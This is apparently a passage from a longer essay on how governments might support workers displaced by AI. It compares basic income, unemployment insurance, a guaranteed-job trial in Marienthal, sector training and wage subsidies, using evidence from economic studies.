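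A 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, argues that a guaranteed income would have kept many people from moving into new kinds of work in the past. In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers were on farms. Machines then replaced most farm work, and factories employed many of the people who would otherwise have farmed. If the government had paid everyone enough to live on modestly, the essay argues, millions would have stayed at home and the country would have had fewer cars and washing machines. It says the same would have happened after 1979, as manufacturing employment fell from 19.4 million to 12.8 million and services grew.

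But people left farms largely because factories paid more, and they would have kept a basic income after taking a factory job. If the payments had reduced employment by as much as they did in Texas and Illinois, about 1.1 million of the 27.6 million workers of 1900 would have stopped working. A payment large enough to live on might have kept more people at home, but most would probably still have moved. The essay also concedes that if AI destroys a large share of jobs, the economy will be rich enough to afford a basic income, and the government could introduce one then.

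The City Journal article is more concerned with how people would live. It argues that a generous income would support those who already don't work, and that where many people lived this way, others might follow them. It cites the millions of single mothers who took jobs after the American welfare reforms of the 1990s. But before those reforms, a mother lost most of her welfare payment when she found work, whereas she would keep a basic income. The reforms also came during a long boom, when employers were short of staff. No trial in a rich country has lasted long enough to show whether attitudes to work would change over a generation.

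### The replies

Supporters of cash payments answer that the money can help people get back into work. A bookkeeper who loses her job and has rent to pay may have to take the first shop job she finds, whereas with $1,000 a month she might be able to retrain. So far the evidence for this is weak, since recipients in Texas and Illinois did not end up in better jobs than the comparison group.

A basic income also doesn't rule out other help. 凤凰网's *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026) ("Before AI takes the jobs, seven plans for sharing the cake are under way") describes an American pilot, begun in March 2026, that gives people who have lost jobs in fields such as technology and marketing about $1,000 a month for a year, plus training and job coaching. These people would probably have found work sooner than most, so good results would be weak evidence about the prospects of a displaced packer.

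*Economic Policy for AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, compares 24 policies and recommends combining a negative income tax, which pays people on low incomes a top-up that shrinks as they earn more, with government support for chosen industries. AI agents evaluated the policies, so the comparison is closer to a reasoned opinion than to evidence from a trial.

Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that rich countries already know how to support people who don't work. At any time most Americans have no job, because they are children, retired people, carers or students. This is a good answer to the fear of poverty, but a 30-year-old who wants a career needs a way back into work, which a 70-year-old on a pension seldom needs.

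The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends repairing unemployment insurance instead, because it already exists in every US state and can help people in whichever occupations AI affects. One reader objected that benefits usually last about six months, require recipients to keep applying for jobs, and exclude graduates who have never had a job. Removing these limits one by one would eventually turn unemployment insurance into a basic income.

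### What people lose while they are out of work

Some skills fade without practice. In 2008 the economists Per-Anders Edin and Magnus Gustavsson compared the scores of Swedes who took the same literacy tests in 1994 and 1998. A year out of work was associated with a fall of about 5 percentiles in the skill ranking. Other skills remain but lose value. A programmer who stopped working in 2023 may write code as well as ever, but employers now want people who can supervise AI agents.

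People who stop working also lose contacts over time. Many people hear about jobs from former colleagues, who can also vouch for their work. After a few years, those colleagues have moved on or can only describe how the person worked in the past. This may matter most to people with few qualifications, because a recommendation can make up for a weak application form.

Employers also become wary of people who have been out of work for a long time. In a study published in 2013, the economists Kory Kroft, Fabian Lange and Matthew Notowidigdo sent about 12,000 invented applications to American employers. Applicants who had been unemployed for eight months received about 45 per cent fewer replies than those unemployed for one month. This difference was smaller in cities with high unemployment, presumably because employers there were less likely to blame the applicant for a long gap. If AI put millions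 of people out of work, a long gap might therefore count against each of them less, though they would also face more competition for jobs.

Sperling wants to ban hiring software that rejects people because they have been out of work for a long time. A ban would help those who can still do the work but not those whose skills have faded.

Disability pensions are the closest existing example of a long-term income outside work. In a typical year, fewer than 1 in 100 Americans on disability insurance leave it because they have found work. Many, but not all, are too ill to work. The economists Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand studied the roughly 23 per cent of applicants whose result depended on which official decided their case, since some officials are stricter than others. They estimated in 2013 that receiving the benefit lowered employment among recipients in this group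 by 28 percentage points two years later. The benefit made no difference to employment among people with the most severe impairments.

So a long-term income can keep some people out of work who would otherwise have a job. But two American rules discourage people from trying to work. Applicants must show that they cannot do substantial work, and they can lose the benefit if they later earn too much. In 2005 Norway let people whose pensions had begun before 2004 keep more of the pension when they worked. The economists Andreas Kostøl and Magne Mogstad found in 2014 that many recipients under 50 responded by working more, while those closer to retirement did not. Even people who had officially left the labour force could therefore return when they did not have to give up their security.

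A basic income would resemble the relaxed Norwegian pension more than the American one. This is an advantage for anyone who can still do work that employers need. But a basic income does not prevent skills or contacts from fading, and people who score low on cognitive tests, who are already much more likely to be on disability pensions, could need more than a better incentive to work.

### What work gives besides pay

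In the early 1930s the sociologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where most people had lost their jobs when the only factory closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet loans from the village library fell by about half. The researchers described families as unbroken, resigned, desperate or apathetic. One woman wanted her factory job back for more than the money, because "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

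The villagers had also become very poor, and the researchers did not compare them with anyone else. Their apathy may have come from hunger and worry about money as well as from having nothing to do.

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated the effects of work and money in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They offered a randomly chosen group a two-month job. About three days a week, the workers walked around their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what their neighbours were doing. The four rounds took around two and a half hours in total. A second group got the same amount of money for answering a weekly survey, and a third got only a small fee for the survey.

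The workers' wellbeing rose by 0.21 units compared with the third group, on an index that covered depression, stress, self-worth and similar measures. Cash alone raised it by 0.06 units, which could have been due to chance. Workers were also 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed. At the end, 69 per cent of them were willing to work another week without pay, and most of those chose the unpaid work over an easier activity that paid about $2.50.

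The refugees had no legal right to work and spent around eight hours a day resting or sitting idle, so a job may have meant more to them than to someone with a car, friends nearby and a choice of hobbies. The work was also light and part-time, and the employer was easy-going. In an earlier draft, Hussam and colleagues reported that mainly men benefited.

The workers came to feel more valuable to their families, but the researchers found little evidence that spending time with other people or the job's usefulness to the community explained the improvement. If that is generally true, friends and voluntary work may not fully replace a job. A payment that everyone receives automatically would not fully replace one either, since nobody would have earned it for their family.

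The economist Betsey Stevenson doubts that jobs give most people much meaning. According to the Ford School's *Stevenson* (2026), she points out that people in richer countries have a weaker sense of purpose on average, and that purpose depends on ties to other people. She favours a "digital dividend", a regular payment to everyone funded by taxes on AI and data. Her comparison of countries cannot show what happens to a person who loses a job, because rich and poor countries also differ in religion, family life and much else. But she is right that a job is not the only source of purpose, and a dull or humiliating job may provide very little.

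Economics for Inclusive Prosperity reports that recipients in the German basic income trial became more satisfied with their lives and felt a greater sense of purpose, and that much of the improvement lasted after the payments ended. Most of them had jobs, though, so they gained money and freedom without giving up whatever their work provided. The brief suggests that such people benefit most from a basic income, while the long-term unemployed may benefit more from a guaranteed job.

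### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

In October 2020 the Austrian employment service began offering a job to everyone in Gramatneusiedl (the municipality that includes Marienthal) who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner helped to design the programme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). People first had up to eight weeks of training and counselling. Staff then helped them look for an ordinary job, with a subsidy for the employer, and those who did not find one could work for a new social enterprise for up to three years. Everyone earned at least the minimum wage that unions and employers had agreed for the occupation, around €1,500 a month. Nobody had to accept a job, but everyone who was offered one accepted.

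Staff matched the work to each person. People renovated furniture, made clothes, kept public gardens and helped elderly residents, and those with health problems or children to look after could work shorter hours. One 60-year-old man with several degrees had applied for more than 600 jobs in three years before he began organising the local museum's archive. He had struggled to find work because of his age and because he was overqualified, so no count of people with low ability would include him.

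To measure the short-term effects, Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants in pairs of similar people and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. In February 2021, when only the early group had started work, its average income was €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for the others. The early group also scored higher on a measure of what work provides, such as activity and recognition. Their physical and mental health had not clearly changed. Only 43 people answered most of these questions. The early group also had both more money and a job, so unlike the refugee experiment, this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

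The table compares what participants did over the whole programme with what similar unemployed people did in nearby towns.

| Average days per person, October 2020 to March 2024 | Marienthal programme | Other towns |
|---|---|---|
| In a subsidised job | 556 | 38 |
| In an ordinary job without a subsidy | 198 | 169 |
| Self-employed | 17 | 8 |
| Registered as unemployed | 275 | 717 |
| Outside the labour force | 201 | 314 |

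Participants worked more than three times as many days as the comparison group, but 93 per cent of the extra days were in subsidised jobs. They spent only 29 more days in unsubsidised jobs, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The guarantee provided work but did not clearly lead people back to employers who would pay the full wage. The figures end when the programme did, so they do not show how many people kept a job without it.

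Kasy and Lehner found no sign that people stopped looking for work until they qualified for a guaranteed job. People who had been unemployed for less than nine months found jobs faster than those in similar towns. Short-term unemployment also did not clearly rise, as it might have if the social enterprise had taken business from local firms and led them to cut jobs. But Kasy and Lehner could have missed a small loss of other jobs, because total unemployment fell by about 1 percentage point compared with what they expected, and ordinary differences between towns were often that large.

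Up to the end of 2022, the programme cost the employment service and social insurance an extra €388 a month per participant, and raised participants' incomes by €390. In their 2026 brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, the same researchers give less favourable figures, a net cost of about €220 and an income gain of €153. Even by these figures, participants received roughly 70 cents of each extra euro, as well as any other benefits of the work.

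Nobody measured the participants' cognitive ability. More than half had no education beyond the legal minimum, and about 30 per cent had a recorded health condition or disability, so the programme reached people whom employers tend to reject. Its method of adapting each job and continuing to help afterwards resembles the supported employment that worked for some people with much lower IQ scores. This method would probably suit many low scorers, but the programme had only 112 participants, and a national version would need a very large number of staff skilled at adapting jobs and supporting workers.

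A job guarantee depends less on private employers than training or wage subsidies do. Of the 80 people the programme counted as having found a job, 45 worked for the social enterprise. If AI left private firms with little need for labour, a government could still pay people to tend gardens or visit the elderly, provided it could raise the money. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Greg Casar (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, proposes a tax on the use of AI and the computing power behind it. He would adjust the rate so that public jobs appeared as fast as AI eliminated private ones.

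People might find such jobs harder to value if everyone knew a robot could do them better. The refugees' results give some hope, since the job's usefulness to the community did not seem to matter much. But their families presumably saw the pay as earned, and might feel differently about wages for work that nobody needed.

### Training for a particular industry

General training courses have a mixed record, but sector-based programmes have done better. They prepare people for specific jobs in one local industry, such as health care or computer support, and consult its employers about what to teach. In 2022 the economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials and found that these programmes raised earnings by roughly an eighth to a third. Sperling wants governments to expand them because workers will give up time and money to train only if they expect a job at the end.

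These programmes choose their students carefully. Applicants usually have to pass reading and arithmetic tests, often set between American sixth- and tenth-grade level, and persuade staff that they are motivated. In one set of trials, organisers screened about five people for each one they admitted. The typical recruit to Project 100,000, who read at the level of a child of 11 or 12, would have been at or below the minimum.

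Organisers have good reason to screen applicants, because employers will stop cooperating if graduates cannot do the job. But screening makes the results a poor guide to what training would do for everyone. If a programme admits 20 of 100 applicants with similar earnings and raises the pay of those 20 by 20 per cent, the average gain across all 100 is 4 per cent. The other 80 may include most of those at risk of becoming unemployable. A slower course with easier entry might help some of them, though it would cost more per person and employers might value it less.

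Training also depends on employers wanting workers. Casar compares training people during mass unemployment to offering swimming lessons on the Titanic. When jobs are scarce, a trainee may take a job that somebody else would have got. Kasy and Lehner cite a large French experiment in which helping some people search for jobs made it harder for other job seekers to find work. The choice of industry matters too, since a course in computer support could lead people into work that AI is about to take over.

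### Paying employers to hire

The wage subsidy in the Marienthal programme paid employers all of a new worker's labour costs for three months and 66 per cent for the next nine. If a worker costs €2,000 a month, the subsidy covers €17,880 of the first year's €24,000. The firm breaks even that year if the worker adds an average of €510 in value a month, but from the second year the worker has to add the full €2,000 a month.

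This arrangement suits a slow learner who will eventually do the job as well as others, because it pays for the longer training. But somebody whose work will never be worth more than €1,500 a month needs the €500 subsidy for as long as the job lasts, and is likely to lose the job when the subsidy ends, as Jordan Peterson's client did at the bicycle shop. For people with low cognitive ability, how long the subsidy lasts may therefore matter more than how large it is at first.

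Subsidies can also discourage employers from hiring. In 1980 and 1981, officials in Dayton, Ohio, gave some welfare recipients a voucher that promised a subsidy to any employer who hired them. The economist Gary Burtless found that about 13 per cent of those with vouchers got a job, compared with about 21 per cent of similar people without one. Employers seem to have taken the voucher as a sign that something was wrong with the applicant. An employment service that already knows local firms may avoid this by recommending people personally. The review of more recent American trials that Kasy and Lehner cite found some lasting gains from subsidised jobs, especially for the most disadvantaged participants.

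Sperling also wants wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. This would help a programmer who becomes a bookkeeper, but not a packer whom nobody will hire. If jobs were scarce, it could even leave the packer worse off by encouraging specialists to take easier jobs sooner and push other people into lower-skilled work.

Wage subsidies work only if employers want workers, at least at a reduced price. The less a worker's output is worth, the larger the subsidy has to be. If machines made that output almost worthless, the government would pay nearly the whole wage, and the job would differ little from a guaranteed public job.

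A basic income could act like a permanent subsidy if it let people accept lower pay. The hospital laundry worker's labor was worth $11 an hour when the minimum wage was $12. If a basic income covered his rent and food, the government could lower the minimum wage to $10 without leaving him poor, and the laundry could hire him. But a secure income also makes it easier to refuse a bad job. If the basic income led him to refuse laundry work for less than $13 an hour, the laundry still could not pay him enough to take the job.
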